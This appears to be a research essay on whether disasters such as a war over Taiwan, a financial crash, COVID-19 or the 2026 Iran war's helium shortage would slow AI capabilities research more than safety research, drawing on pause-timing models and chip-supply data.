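A catastrophe could come at any point in AI development, so it matters whether pauses help more early or late. In Gan's basic scenario, they help more at the start, when the current model is weak and nearly all of the danger is still to come. But many researchers expect to learn more from stronger models, which would favour a later pause.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) assumes that safety research moves faster once AGI exists. Before then, researchers can study only its predecessors, and in several of the paper's scenarios the risk falls by 5% a year. Once AGI exists but before it is widely deployed, researchers can test the actual system and use it to help them. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next 12. After that, the rate drops to 5–10% a year and eventually to 2%. At these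 rates, a pause of about 16 months right after AGI becomes possible would cut the risk by nearly half, while a pause of the same length before AGI would cut it by 6–7%.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Gan tests a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months and half of the early knowledge stops being useful as models grow stronger. The best time to begin a 12-month pause then moves from the start of that period to month 9.2, but waiting until then lowers the probability of catastrophe by only three percentage points more than pausing immediately. If productivity triples and early knowledge keeps its value, an immediate pause is still best. The best timing therefore depends heavily on whether lessons from today's models will still apply to much stronger ones. Bostrom's large early gains from studying a finished AGI go well beyond anything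 Gan tests.

If Bostrom is right, a disaster would have to strike within a short window to help alignment much. One that struck ten years too early would slow AI when safety research was progressing more slowly, and the slowdown might end before the most productive stage began.

Bostrom also uses an unusual standard of value in his paper. He considers what would be best for people alive now and leaves the survival of future generations for later work. He compares humanity to a patient deciding when to have risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 by keeping death rates at the level of healthy 20-year-olds. Under these assumptions, people who might have been saved die during each year of delay.

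Even so, waiting can be worthwhile when safety research is making progress. If launching AI today carried a 50% risk of catastrophe and the risk fell by a tenth of its value each year, the best wait in Bostrom's simplest timing model would be 9.4 years. With a 20% risk, it would be about eight months. If the risk did not fall at all, the best choice would be to launch at once, except at a risk of 99%, where it would be never to launch. Delay alone has no value in this calculation, so a disaster that stopped safety research would only cause deaths.

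Disasters also change how much people lose by waiting. Bostrom considers a doubling of the background death rate around the time AGI becomes possible. In one scenario with an initial risk of 20%, this shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.6 months, because people have more reason to want advanced AI's help quickly. Survivors of a war or pandemic might reason the same way, which could make a cautious restart less likely.

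### Other dangers during the wait

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, asks when superintelligence should arrive to minimise the total risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, a question Bostrom leaves aside. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing such a catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment work lowers this by about one percentage point. At that rate, alignment would take about 50 years to solve.

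He compares this with the risks that build up while people wait. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and events such as asteroid strikes, he gets a total of about 0.003% a year. A year of alignment work therefore removes about 300 times as much risk as a year of waiting adds. If these were the only other dangers, he thinks people could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

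McAleese adds Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other human-made risks, most of them unforeseen, and gets a total risk of about 8% this century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could help prevent these catastrophes, so it might be better for it to come before the other new technologies. But he would rather slow all the dangerous technologies together.

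A disaster might, by accident, change the order in which AI and other technologies arrive. A worldwide depression would slow engineered biology as well as AI, leaving their order roughly unchanged. A shortage of advanced chips would mainly delay AI, so people would have to face the other technologies without its help.

Neither McAleese nor Gan knows how much a month of safety work lowers the risk, and their guesses differ widely. Three extra months, the gain in the top row of the table, would lower it by about a quarter of a percentage point at McAleese's rate. At Gan's fitted rate, three months of safety work done before the 18-month period began would lower the probability of catastrophe by about nine points, from 75% to 66%. Part of the difference may be real, since Gan is describing a time when strong AI systems are already available to study, but most of it probably reflects how little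 anyone knows about the effect of safety work.

The guess matters because a disaster also changes how people behave. McAleese thinks war is unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe but could make AI more dangerous by worsening relations between countries and pushing them to compete over technology. At his rate, a war that made AI one percentage point more dangerous would cancel the benefit of a year of alignment work, which is several times the gain in any row of the table. At Gan's rate, a month of safety work is worth about three points, so a small increase in recklessness would matter much less.

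### When nobody controls the pause

These papers model deliberate pauses, and their best results require a lot of control. Gan mainly asks whether a regulator could promise to keep the monthly hazard below about 0.05 without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be at least 57 times that ceiling. Even with every chip on safety research, learning enough to meet the ceiling would take at least 17 months.

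The policy that keeps both promises gives all chips to safety research for a year. By then the stock of chips has quadrupled, so development can resume at its original pace with an eighth of them, and safety research gets the rest. Customers get nothing for 30 months. At the productivity Gan assumes, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 2%. No blackout or crash would divide the chips that way, and a company short of revenue would have strong reasons to serve its customers first.

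People who control a pause can also decide when it ends. Bostrom models a developer who tests an AGI as safety work proceeds, launching early if the results are good and waiting longer if they are bad. The benefit comes from responding to the results, and an involuntary pause would not last longer if they were bad.

Bostrom thinks nobody has full control over when AGI arrives, and he lists ways even a deliberate pause could backfire. A pause might come too early to be useful. It might exempt national security, moving AI work into military projects with less openness and perhaps less competent alignment research. It might cause a recession that makes people see the world as a fight over limited resources, or create an overhang that makes later progress explosive. It would also prolong exposure to dangers that better AI could reduce.

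All of these could also follow a disaster, and a war or depression would bring the military shift or the recession from the start. Some of his other worries would not apply. Nobody would lose credibility by calling for a pause that turned out to be unnecessary, and governments would not need to build a surveillance system to enforce it.

The effect on rivals is harder to predict. Gan's main model leaves out competitors and represents the leader's advantage as a one-year limit on delay. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper, adds a follower that would need 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause, but fewer than six after both sides had complied for 24 months. If an involuntary pause had a similar effect, the leading developer would restart with less time for safety work than it had before the disaster. A war that destroyed the follower's data centres could instead give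 the leader more time.

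## Measurements of what AI research can do without new chips

The speed of capabilities research during a shock (c) and the time developers regain afterwards (G) both depend on chips. If capabilities research needs constantly growing compute, a disaster that cuts off the supply will slow it severely. But if most progress comes from better ideas, researchers can continue with the chips they already have. Several studies published since 2025 help to estimate c roughly. There is less evidence on G, which varies with the kind of disaster.

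### Chips that pile up and ideas that wait

Hardware overhang is a build-up of chips, or an improvement in them, while developers are not training larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an estimate that the compute used to train notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year. Suppose a government banned larger training runs for two years while chip plants kept working and developers kept buying chips for other purposes. At that growth rate, a developer could start a run after the ban with about 17 times as much compute as its last one. Safety researchers would never get to study the intermediate models it would otherwise have trained.

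Algorithmic overhang builds up because researchers can devise new training methods on a few chips but need a large cluster to show that the methods work at full scale. It could build up even during a war that destroyed the chip plants. Chips would not accumulate, so developers would restart with those they had when the war began, minus any that had broken, and wait for the plants to be rebuilt. The part of G that comes from hardware would therefore be close to zero.

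In a financial crash, chip plants would receive fewer orders, so the world's stock of chips would probably grow more slowly. Many existing chips would sit idle, and bankrupt companies would sell their data centres cheaply to whoever still had money. When investors returned, developers could buy computing power quickly and the plants could raise output without being rebuilt, so a crash would end more like a ban than the other disasters considered here would.

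Even when chips pile up, the size of the jump is uncertain. A search of the history of other technologies found no clear example of a comparable jump, according to PulseAugur's *AI safety researchers debate hardware overhang risk from paused development*, a machine-written summary. This may be because hardware overhang rarely matters, or because nobody has halted another technology while its main input kept getting cheaper.

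### How much progress came from ideas alone

Developers improve their models by using more compute and by finding methods that get more out of the same compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods cut the computing operations needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. If researchers could keep finding such gains with a fixed stock of chips, a chip shortage would hurt capabilities research much less than one would expect from the loss of hardware.

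Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, checked this by training small language models with improvements removed. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). The team varied one innovation at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most single changes saved less than half the compute. All the changes they tested, including the switch from an older network design to the current one, together cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even after the team added other researchers' estimates for changes it had not tested, such as better training text, the total saving for small models stayed below a factor of 100.

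The missing gains seem to appear only at larger scale. After 2017, the Transformer, the design underlying today's language models, replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one piece at a time. When the team trained both at a range of sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2017 gave about 77-fold. Later refinements to the Transformer showed almost no such growth. By the team's calculations, a better rule for dividing compute between a model's size and the amount of text it reads also gave larger gains in larger runs.

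Extended to 2023 compute levels, these results give a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the better rule for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally, the Transformer and the better rule make up 88% of the total.

Much of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas may therefore have been two old ideas yielding larger gains as compute grew. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes from the paper that one scale-dependent improvement, measured against an old method, can look like a series of later ones. A shortage of chips would stop that kind of progress at once. It would also make new ideas harder to recognise, because a method that helps only in large runs looks unimpressive in small ones. Researchers short of chips might discard a method as important as the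 Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including those from semiconductor supply chains, may substantially slow progress in algorithms.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson and colleagues sorted the innovations of the past decade by whether they need large amounts of compute. They put the Transformer in the group that does, together with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. They put refinements such as layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a manageable range, and FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one of the Transformer's main calculations, in the second group. They credited a large portion of the gains in language models to this second group and expected researchers to find more such methods even where export controls kept advanced hardware from them.

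The two papers mostly agree about which ideas need compute but differ about how much the others help. Gundlach and colleagues have the better evidence on that point because they tested it by training models of different sizes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay that relies heavily on their work, reaches a similar figure, made up of the gain from the Transformer plus perhaps another factor of ten since 2018 from changes to the core learning method.

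Their own figure for 2023 is still an extrapolation from tiny models to far larger ones. They report that the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the measured difference in trend is wrong by a quarter, but more careful tuning of the LSTMs might shrink the gap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from test scores, assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale and leaves the alternative to future work. Whether the benefit depends on scale is still an open question for the largest models, which matter most here.

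*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models the pessimistic extreme. Economists usually write C = A × T, where C is capabilities, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms can raise capabilities without limit. In the pessimistic extreme, this formula holds only while T is larger than A. If compute stopped growing, better algorithms could raise capabilities only as far as T².

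The same paper gives another possible reason for the findings of Gundlach and colleagues. Researchers may have developed methods that favour large scale because compute was growing. In a long shortage, methods that work on a fixed stock of chips would be the most valuable, and thousands of well-paid people would start looking for them. If this explanation is right, the record of 2012 to 2023 understates what researchers could do without new chips.

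### A rough range for the capability rate

These figures allow a crude estimate of c for a disaster that stops the growth of compute but leaves existing chips running. Suppose progress is the growth in effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. In a normal year compute grows 4.1-fold and efficiency grows as well. During the shortage only some of the gains in efficiency continue, so

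c = ln(gain that continues) / [ln(4.1) + ln(normal gain in efficiency)]

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| What continues without new chips | Normal yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly gain that continues | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the progress in methods that Ho and colleagues estimate | 2.83-fold | 2.83-fold | 0.42 |
| All the progress in methods that Gundlach and colleagues estimate | 2.1-fold | 2.1-fold | 0.34 |
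| Only the part that Gundlach and colleagues find at every scale | 2.1-fold | 1.09-fold | 0.04 |

The bottom row is probably too low because it leaves out new breakthroughs, and even a stock of chips frozen at today's level is large enough for a new design to produce gains. The top row is likely too high because it assumes that ideas don't need more compute.

All three rows use data from before 2024, and developers have since found other ways to improve models. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved models as much as a tenfold increase in the compute used for the first and largest stage of training. At 4.1-fold a year, compute takes about 20 months to grow that much. But reasoning models use much more compute per answer, so a developer without new chips could serve fewer customers with them.

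These rates can serve as values of c in the formula for months of safety work. If safety research recovers fully, it gains from a shock only when f exceeds c + G/D. After a war that destroyed chip plants, G might be near zero, and safety researchers would need to work at more than 4% to 42% of their normal speed, depending on the rate used. If a crash slowed capabilities research to the same rates but developers later regained half the lost time, the threshold would be 52% to 71%. On this measure alone, losing the plants is better for alignment than a crash. But a war would also affect the safety field in many other ways, and the formula leaves out how recklessly a government at war might use the AI it already had.

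### Twenty months or fifteen years

Most of the world's advanced chips come from the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre on Taiwan's options, Yadav and Reason put TSMC's share of the most advanced kinds at nearly 90%.

Published estimates of how long chipmaking would take to recover from a war over Taiwan vary widely. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quotes one of 20 months and another of perhaps 15 years. The shorter estimate is the time other firms would need to catch up with TSMC. The longer one, from ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, is how long global production might stay at the level of the early 2000s if a war or an embargo destroyed Taiwan's whole chip industry, including makers of specialised materials as well as TSMC.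 A rival such as Samsung or Intel could match TSMC's best technology in a test plant long before anyone could match its output.

ChinaTalk expects the rebuilding to cost trillions of dollars, and attributes the delay to the time needed to build plants and their tools and to recover the engineers' know-how. By contrast, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed about $23 billion in subsidies in *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* as enough for the United States to meet its own demand for advanced processors until about 2027. That plan covered one country and one kind of chip, assumed that companies would pay much of the cost and relied on TSMC's help. CSET also points out that one manufacturer's processors can't directly replace another's, so a company that lost its supplier would have to adapt its designs before a new plant could make them.

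Even TSMC seems unable to move quickly abroad. According to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs a Success*, its early American plant, WaferTech, took four years to reach normal operations, and profit margins on identical products stayed 20–25% below those in Taiwan. WaferTech had help from TSMC's engineers, which a rebuilding effort after a war might lack.

Yadav and Reason explain why captured or lightly damaged plants might not restart either. The lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon might not work well for even a day without someone managing them, and engineers could ruin them by contaminating a mirror or a laser. Much of what the engineers know is tacit, and those who escaped might find better jobs elsewhere and never return. A Taiwanese government researcher cited in Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome-inspired missile protection* said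 a missile strike on the Hsinchu science park, where many of Taiwan's chip companies work, could make new iPhones unavailable for three years.

The 15-year figure looks too pessimistic for advanced AI chips today, because TSMC now runs a plant in Arizona and AI developers would outbid carmakers and phone companies for whatever it and Intel could produce. But 20 months looks optimistic for replacing the lost volume, since that figure covers how long rivals would take to catch up in technology and leaves out the effect of a war on the world economy. Insurance Journal (2026) published an estimate that a war over Taiwan would shrink American output by 6.6% and Chinese output by 11% in the first year, and warned that stock markets, which depend heavily on enthusiasm for AI, could collapse. Companies would have to raise money for new plants under those conditions.

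The length of the shortage matters most if c is high. At the rates in the table above, developers would make the equivalent of one to eight months of normal progress over 20 months, and seven to 76 months over 15 years. If dangerous AI were 48 months of normal work away, developers at the highest rate would build it after about nine and a half years, even if the plants had not recovered. These estimates assume that the old chips would keep working, but many would fail.

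Older chip plants would also fill part of the gap. Yadav and Reason estimate that training a leading model on older kinds of chip would cost less than 10 to 20 times as much as on the newest. That would be painful for companies, but it equals only about two years of growth in compute at the usual rate, and a government that considered AI essential to winning a war could pay it. Smaller disruptions might have little effect. The war in Iran had already reduced helium supplies, but Epoch AI, a research institute, judged in *War in Iran and AI* that even a long conflict would have little effect on compute growth unless it escalated dramatically.

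*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that the United States could keep much of its lead in such a chip shortage, since China also depends on Taiwan for chips and would lose access to American chips. The author is very unsure about this and adds that China's own plants, though less advanced, would probably keep running. If China's output then grew faster than America's, the leading developers would have less room for caution when the shortage ended.

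### What safety research needs

No experiment like that of Gundlach and colleagues gives a value for f, so it has to be estimated from what each kind of safety work uses. A chip shortage would hardly affect theorists and policy analysts, who need little besides a salary. Interpretability researchers, who examine the inner workings of trained models, can do much of their work on small models or on larger ones that companies have released publicly.

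Results from small models may not carry over to large ones, though. In the work on algorithms, the gains measured in small models totaled about 76, less than a fortieth of the 3,360 extrapolated to 2023. Nobody knows whether safety methods change with scale in a similar way. If they do, a field confined to small models for years could become confident in techniques that fail on the next generation of models.

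Researchers could still work on the strongest existing models in a shortage, but safety teams would compete with customers for chips, especially for experiments that involve training, such as Anthropic's with the 80 flawed practice tasks. A company that badly needed capacity could also switch off its monitors. If monitoring uses as much compute as OpenAI estimates, that would free a sixth of the chips that run the models and monitors. An outside group such as METR would depend on the company being willing to give it access when every chip could be earning money.

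If AI systems take over much of alignment research, as Carlsmith hopes, a chip shortage would also limit the research workforce. Automated researchers could keep working on existing chips, but a company could not keep adding copies as it would in normal years, and it would wait longer for better ones, because those come from capabilities research. Safety research would then slow for many of the same reasons as capabilities research, and the difference between f and c would shrink. How people divided the chips would matter more than the disaster itself.

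A financial crash could have the opposite effect. Donors who still had money could rent idle chips cheaply and run automated researchers on them without finding and training new staff. Developers who still had money could do the same for capabilities, and they would probably have much more to spend.

### Belrose's case that pauses backfire

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that alignment research makes progress only when researchers have capable models to test their ideas on. She treated the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 as an example of what a pause would be like. Alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy on LessWrong and ran occasional toy experiments. Belrose thought this did very little good. She said the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had admitted that its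 theoretical work failed. She also said false ideas had spread because no experiment could refute them. She expected a pause to bring another "winter" like this.

Belrose's other main argument was that a pause that let chips or ideas accumulate would make a sudden jump in capability more likely when it ended. She believed that almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from such jumps, because researchers then have little time to find and correct a fault before the next, stronger system arrives. She also expected laboratories in the pausing countries to break the rules and put less emphasis on safety, according to the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Nora Belrose*, and she feared that a world government strong enough to enforce a pause could become a permanent tyranny.

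Some critics rejected Belrose's reading of the record. One wrote that the failure of early theory does not prove that experiments on current models will succeed, because alignment may be very hard. The same critic argued that training a chatbot to be helpful and harmless gives it a nicer character to play without giving it the intended goals. Another participant in the debate over pauses cared more about the total time available than about time with powerful models, and would accept a small overhang in exchange for a moderate delay. That person was more pessimistic than Belrose about alignment, but more optimistic that today's research would apply to stronger systems.

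Others said Belrose was attacking a plan that nobody had proposed. They wanted a pause only as a bridge to international rules that would still restrict dangerous systems after the pause ended. One agreed with her that a temporary pause followed by lifting every limit would make a sudden jump more likely. Belrose answered that governments would probably never agree on lasting rules, so a failed or partial pause was the realistic case to consider.

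Her critics' reply does not apply to a disaster, because a disaster creates no rules that would take effect when the pause ends. An involuntary pause therefore resembles the kind that both sides thought dangerous, except where the loss of chip plants prevents hardware from piling up. Her fears about illegal laboratories and a tyrannical enforcer do not apply either, since there would be no ban to evade or enforce.

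Her prediction of a winter is less convincing for a shortage today than for the years before 2020, because researchers would keep the powerful existing models. It would be much more convincing if a disaster cut off electricity or closed the companies that hold the models, since most outside researchers would then have to return to theory and toy experiments.

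## How AI fared in the pandemic of 2020 and the war of 2026

Belrose drew her evidence from the years before alignment researchers had capable models. Two later disasters are more direct evidence about shocks. The COVID-19 pandemic closed offices, laboratories and borders in much of the world from March 2020. The war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began early in 2026, cut off about a third of the world's helium, which chip plants need, and put several data centres in the Gulf out of action.

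Neither the pandemic nor the war visibly slowed capabilities research, so neither gave alignment researchers much extra time. They are more useful as evidence of who doesn't get enough when a resource becomes scarce.

### AI research during COVID-19

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, about two months after lockdowns began in Europe and North America. It must have done nearly all the work beforehand, so GPT-3 is weak evidence about research under lockdown. AlphaFold 2, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins from Google's AI company DeepMind, is better evidence. DeepMind entered it in an international prediction contest in mid-2020, while most of the staff were working from home. In November the organisers announced that many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. Training took only about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI processors, so the project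 did not depend on a large new supply of chips.

Training runs also kept growing. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ computing operations to train GPT-3. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022, are around 2 × 10²⁵, more than 60 times as much. At the usual growth rate of 4.1-fold a year, compute would have grown about 24-fold between GPT-3's publication and that date, or about 54-fold if the count starts in the autumn of 2019. Two record runs by one company are a small sample that probably overstates growth, but they show no sign of a pause.

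Other measures also rose through most of the pandemic. NeurIPS, in the first row of the table, is one of the largest AI research conferences. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train AI.

| Measure | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers submitted to NeurIPS | 6,700 | 9,500 | 9,100 | 10,400 |
| Worldwide chip sales | $412 billion | $440 billion | $556 billion | $574 billion |
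| Nvidia's data-centre revenue (financial years ending the following January) | $3.0 billion | $6.7 billion | $10.6 billion | $15.0 billion |

Part of Nvidia's growth in 2020 came from buying Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. NeurIPS submissions rose by about 40% in 2020, as they had the year before, and then dipped in 2021. Stanford University's AI Index reported that private investment in AI grew by about 9% in 2020 and more than doubled in 2021. It fell by about a quarter in 2022, when central banks were raising interest rates and most lockdowns had ended. Higher interest rates seem to have hurt AI investment more than the virus did, though OpenAI trained GPT-4 and released ChatGPT in 2022.

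The chip shortage of 2021 mostly hurt industries other than AI. Carmakers cancelled chip orders in the spring of 2020 because they expected a long slump, and chip plants gave the capacity to makers of laptops and other electronics. When demand for cars recovered, the carmakers had lost their place in the queue and built millions fewer vehicles as a result. A safety organisation that gave up its computing contracts or let its staff go early in a recession could have the same trouble getting them back.

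The pandemic could still have delayed AI developers by a few months without leaving a clear trace in these figures. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a developer that falls three months behind uses about 30% less compute at any given date than it otherwise would have. Outside estimates of the compute used in a single training run can easily be wrong by a factor of two, or about six months of growth.

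### Which scientists lost time

Surveys of scientists can detect smaller losses. In April 2020 the economist Kyle Myers and colleagues surveyed about 4,500 scientists who led research groups in the United States and Europe. Their average working week had fallen from 61 hours to 54. Biologists, chemists and others who depend on physical laboratories reported spending 30–40% less time on research. Losses were smallest in fields such as computer science, mathematics, statistics and economics. Women lost somewhat more time than men. Scientists with a child of five or younger lost the most, about 17% of their research time on top of what comparable colleagues lost.

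Some of the same researchers ran a second survey in January 2021. Research time had mostly recovered, but scientists were starting fewer new projects. Those who had not turned to studying COVID-19 started about a third fewer in 2020 than in 2019. Unlike the loss of hours, this decline was similar across fields, including computer science. It may partly explain why NeurIPS submissions dipped in 2021, since fewer new projects in 2020 would lead to fewer papers the next year. Researchers may also have sent more papers to rival conferences.

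A field that lost 10% of its working time for a year would end up about five weeks behind, which is far too little to show in compute trends. The delay would also make little difference to alignment unless safety and capabilities research lost very different amounts of time, and the surveys give no reason to think they did. Safety researchers in 2020 mostly worked in computer science, mathematics or philosophy. A very small team could still have lost a lot if its most experienced member had toddlers at home.

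### Safety research in the same years

The safety field grew during the pandemic. In December 2020, Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI after disagreements about the company's direction, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. Christiano left OpenAI in January 2021 and started the Alignment Research Center, whose project on testing models for dangerous abilities began in 2022 and later became METR. Redwood Research, which along with METR examined OpenAI's safeguards in 2026, was also founded in 2021. McAleese estimated in 2022 that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 100 on related non-technical work.

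OpenAI's alignment researchers published some of their best-known work in this period. In 2020 they trained a language model to write better summaries by rewarding it for summaries that people preferred. Early in 2022 they applied the method to a wider range of tasks, and people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used a similar method to train ChatGPT. This work made models better at doing what users intend and also much easier to sell, so it could count as either alignment or capabilities research.

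The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's experience in 2020 is the nearest thing to a direct test of how Yudkowsky's patient theorists would fare. In March it moved most of its operations to more rural areas and relied more on remote work, and at the end of the year it told supporters that it was largely happy with the results. In the same update, it reported limited progress in the research directions it had begun in 2017. Most of that work came before the pandemic, so lockdowns probably don't explain the limited progress.

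This history doesn't show how fast the field would have grown without COVID-19. Rapid growth from a few hundred people could hide losses that would be obvious in a larger field. Several of the new organisations also came about because people left OpenAI for reasons largely unrelated to the virus. On this evidence, f and c were both probably close to 1.

### Why the pandemic is a weak test

AI research was unusually easy to do from home. Researchers could start training runs with a laptop and an internet connection, and a small crew could look after the data centre. Chip plants in Taiwan and South Korea stayed open for most of the pandemic.

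Governments in rich countries also spent enormous sums on wages, loans and payments to households, and central banks cut interest rates. People stuck at home bought computers and used more online services, which raised the income and share prices of the technology companies that pay for much AI research. Donors whose wealth was in technology shares also gained. In a depression that governments could not offset, both companies and donors would be short of money.

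The virus killed mostly old people, so it killed few AI researchers. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed many young adults, and a similar disease today would take experienced researchers away from both alignment and capabilities work.

COVID-19 is therefore good evidence that AI research can continue through a year of closed offices, but we can infer little from it about a shock that removes chips, electricity, money or many researchers.

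### The warnings of spring 2026

The Iran war threatened chips and money more directly. In February Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, trapping Qatar's helium. In March it struck Ras Laffan, the Qatari complex where companies extract helium as a by-product of natural gas. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, reported that Taiwan had bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, which left its chipmakers more exposed than any other major buyer.

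That spring Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry* listed five dangers. Chip plants might run short of helium and bromine. Higher energy prices might make chips more expensive. Companies might stop building data centres in the Gulf, and Gulf funds might invest less in American AI companies. The article treated the fifth danger, a general shortage of money, as the most serious, because AI companies rely on continual new investment and the war might push up interest rates. South Korea, the largest supplier of memory chips, reportedly had enough helium to last until June.

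Two researchers at the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, were less worried about helium, arguing in The Indian Express' *West Asia war has exposed the fragility of our trillion-dollar AI investment* that technology companies could afford to outbid other buyers for what remained. They worried more about energy, since South Korea imports 70% of its fossil fuel through the strait, and about a long war causing high inflation and a stagnant economy.

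Energy matters less to AI developers themselves. Transformer put energy at an estimated 2–6% of the cost of developing a model, so doubling energy prices would raise the total cost by only about that much.

### Who went short of helium

The helium shortage lasted into October, when CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling* described suppliers rationing their customers. American helium exports had risen by 70% since the start of the war, mostly to supply chip-making countries, and suppliers were also drawing on helium stored in underground salt caverns. Some governments protected their own industries. *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June* (Zafar, 2026) reports that China froze its helium exports in July, though it produces only about 1.6% of the world's supply.

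Chipmakers came through the helium shortage. They use about a fifth of the world's helium, and the two thirds that remained on the market was more than three times what they needed. Some of it would not have suited them, because before the war chipmakers in Asia had approved only Qatar and the American company Exxon as sources. But they could pay more than most buyers. By November, five months after South Korea's stocks were due to run out, a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any company shutting a plant. The Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix had said earlier in the year that there was almost no chance the shortage would affect it.

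Smaller buyers had a harder time. Joe Sachleben runs a laboratory at the University of Chicago whose magnetic-resonance machines break if they run out of liquid helium. His supplier offered him half of what he had used the year before, so he had to decide which machine to give up. He found a second supplier, but it could not guarantee deliveries and later warned that it was about to run out. One supplier also rationed helium to Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, but the company had two other suppliers and still planned to double its production.

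Sachleben's laboratory does medical research, not AI safety research, but a university group or non-profit would be in a similar position in a chip shortage. As long as prices rationed the supply, the industry would lose little, and buyers with small budgets and one supplier would lose first. For alignment, this means f would fall while c hardly changed.

Helium may still become a constraint. CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* reported Qatar's estimate that Ras Laffan would need at least three years to return to full operation. The helium in the caverns will eventually run out. In October the American government added helium to its list of critical materials, which made more federal financing available to producers, according to CBS News' *U.S. designates helium a critical material following 60 Minutes report*, but new wells will take years to supply much gas.

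### Chips and capital by the autumn

Industry figures for the third quarter of 2026 show no sign of the feared shortage of chips or money. Chen (2026), in *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter*, reported sales of $517.7 billion, up 24.1% on the previous quarter. Prime's *Мировые продажи полупроводников в III квартале выросли на 24%* (2026) gave the year-on-year increase for September. SEMI (2026), an association of companies that supply chip plants, publishes figures for manufacturing equipment and for shipments, measured by area, of silicon wafers, the discs on which plants make most chips. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* relayed the Financial Times' total for capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft.

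| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers shipped, third quarter (million square inches) | 3,313 | 3,756 | +13% |
| Billings for chipmaking equipment, third quarter | about $34 billion | $48.8 billion | +45% |
| Worldwide chip sales, September | about $70 billion | $172.6 billion | +147% |
| Capital spending by the four companies, third quarter | $113 billion | $207 billion | +83% |

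The wafer figure is the best of these for judging physical output. Sales grew about ten times as fast, so most of the increase in revenue came from higher prices and a shift to more expensive chips. Memory prices had already risen several-fold before the war because manufacturers were moving production to the kind of memory that AI chips use. The war may have raised prices further, in which case developers got somewhat fewer chips for their money, but their spending rose so much that they must still have bought a great many. The equipment figure (SEMI reported a third straight record quarter) matters for later years because it means companies were adding chip plants during the war.

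Forecasts of capital spending for 2026 also rose after the war began. The four companies' plans totalled over $640 billion in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). The small cut in October came from Microsoft, which blamed other firms' late deliveries of data-centre capacity.

Transformer's warning about money may turn out to have been early. In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together took in $36.4 billion more than they spent. In the same quarter of 2026, they spent $45.2 billion more than they took in. Alphabet planned to sell securities worth $85 billion, and Meta planned to sell $95 billion. The four companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after the results came out, and technology shares fell again in November. Companies that buy chips with borrowed money would be much more exposed to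 a crash than companies that buy them out of profits. But investors seemed worried about the spending itself, and it is hard to say how much the war added.

The amount Gulf funds invested is also hard to judge. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) said in the spring that their long-term plans had not changed, but Gulf states were reviewing how they used their funds.

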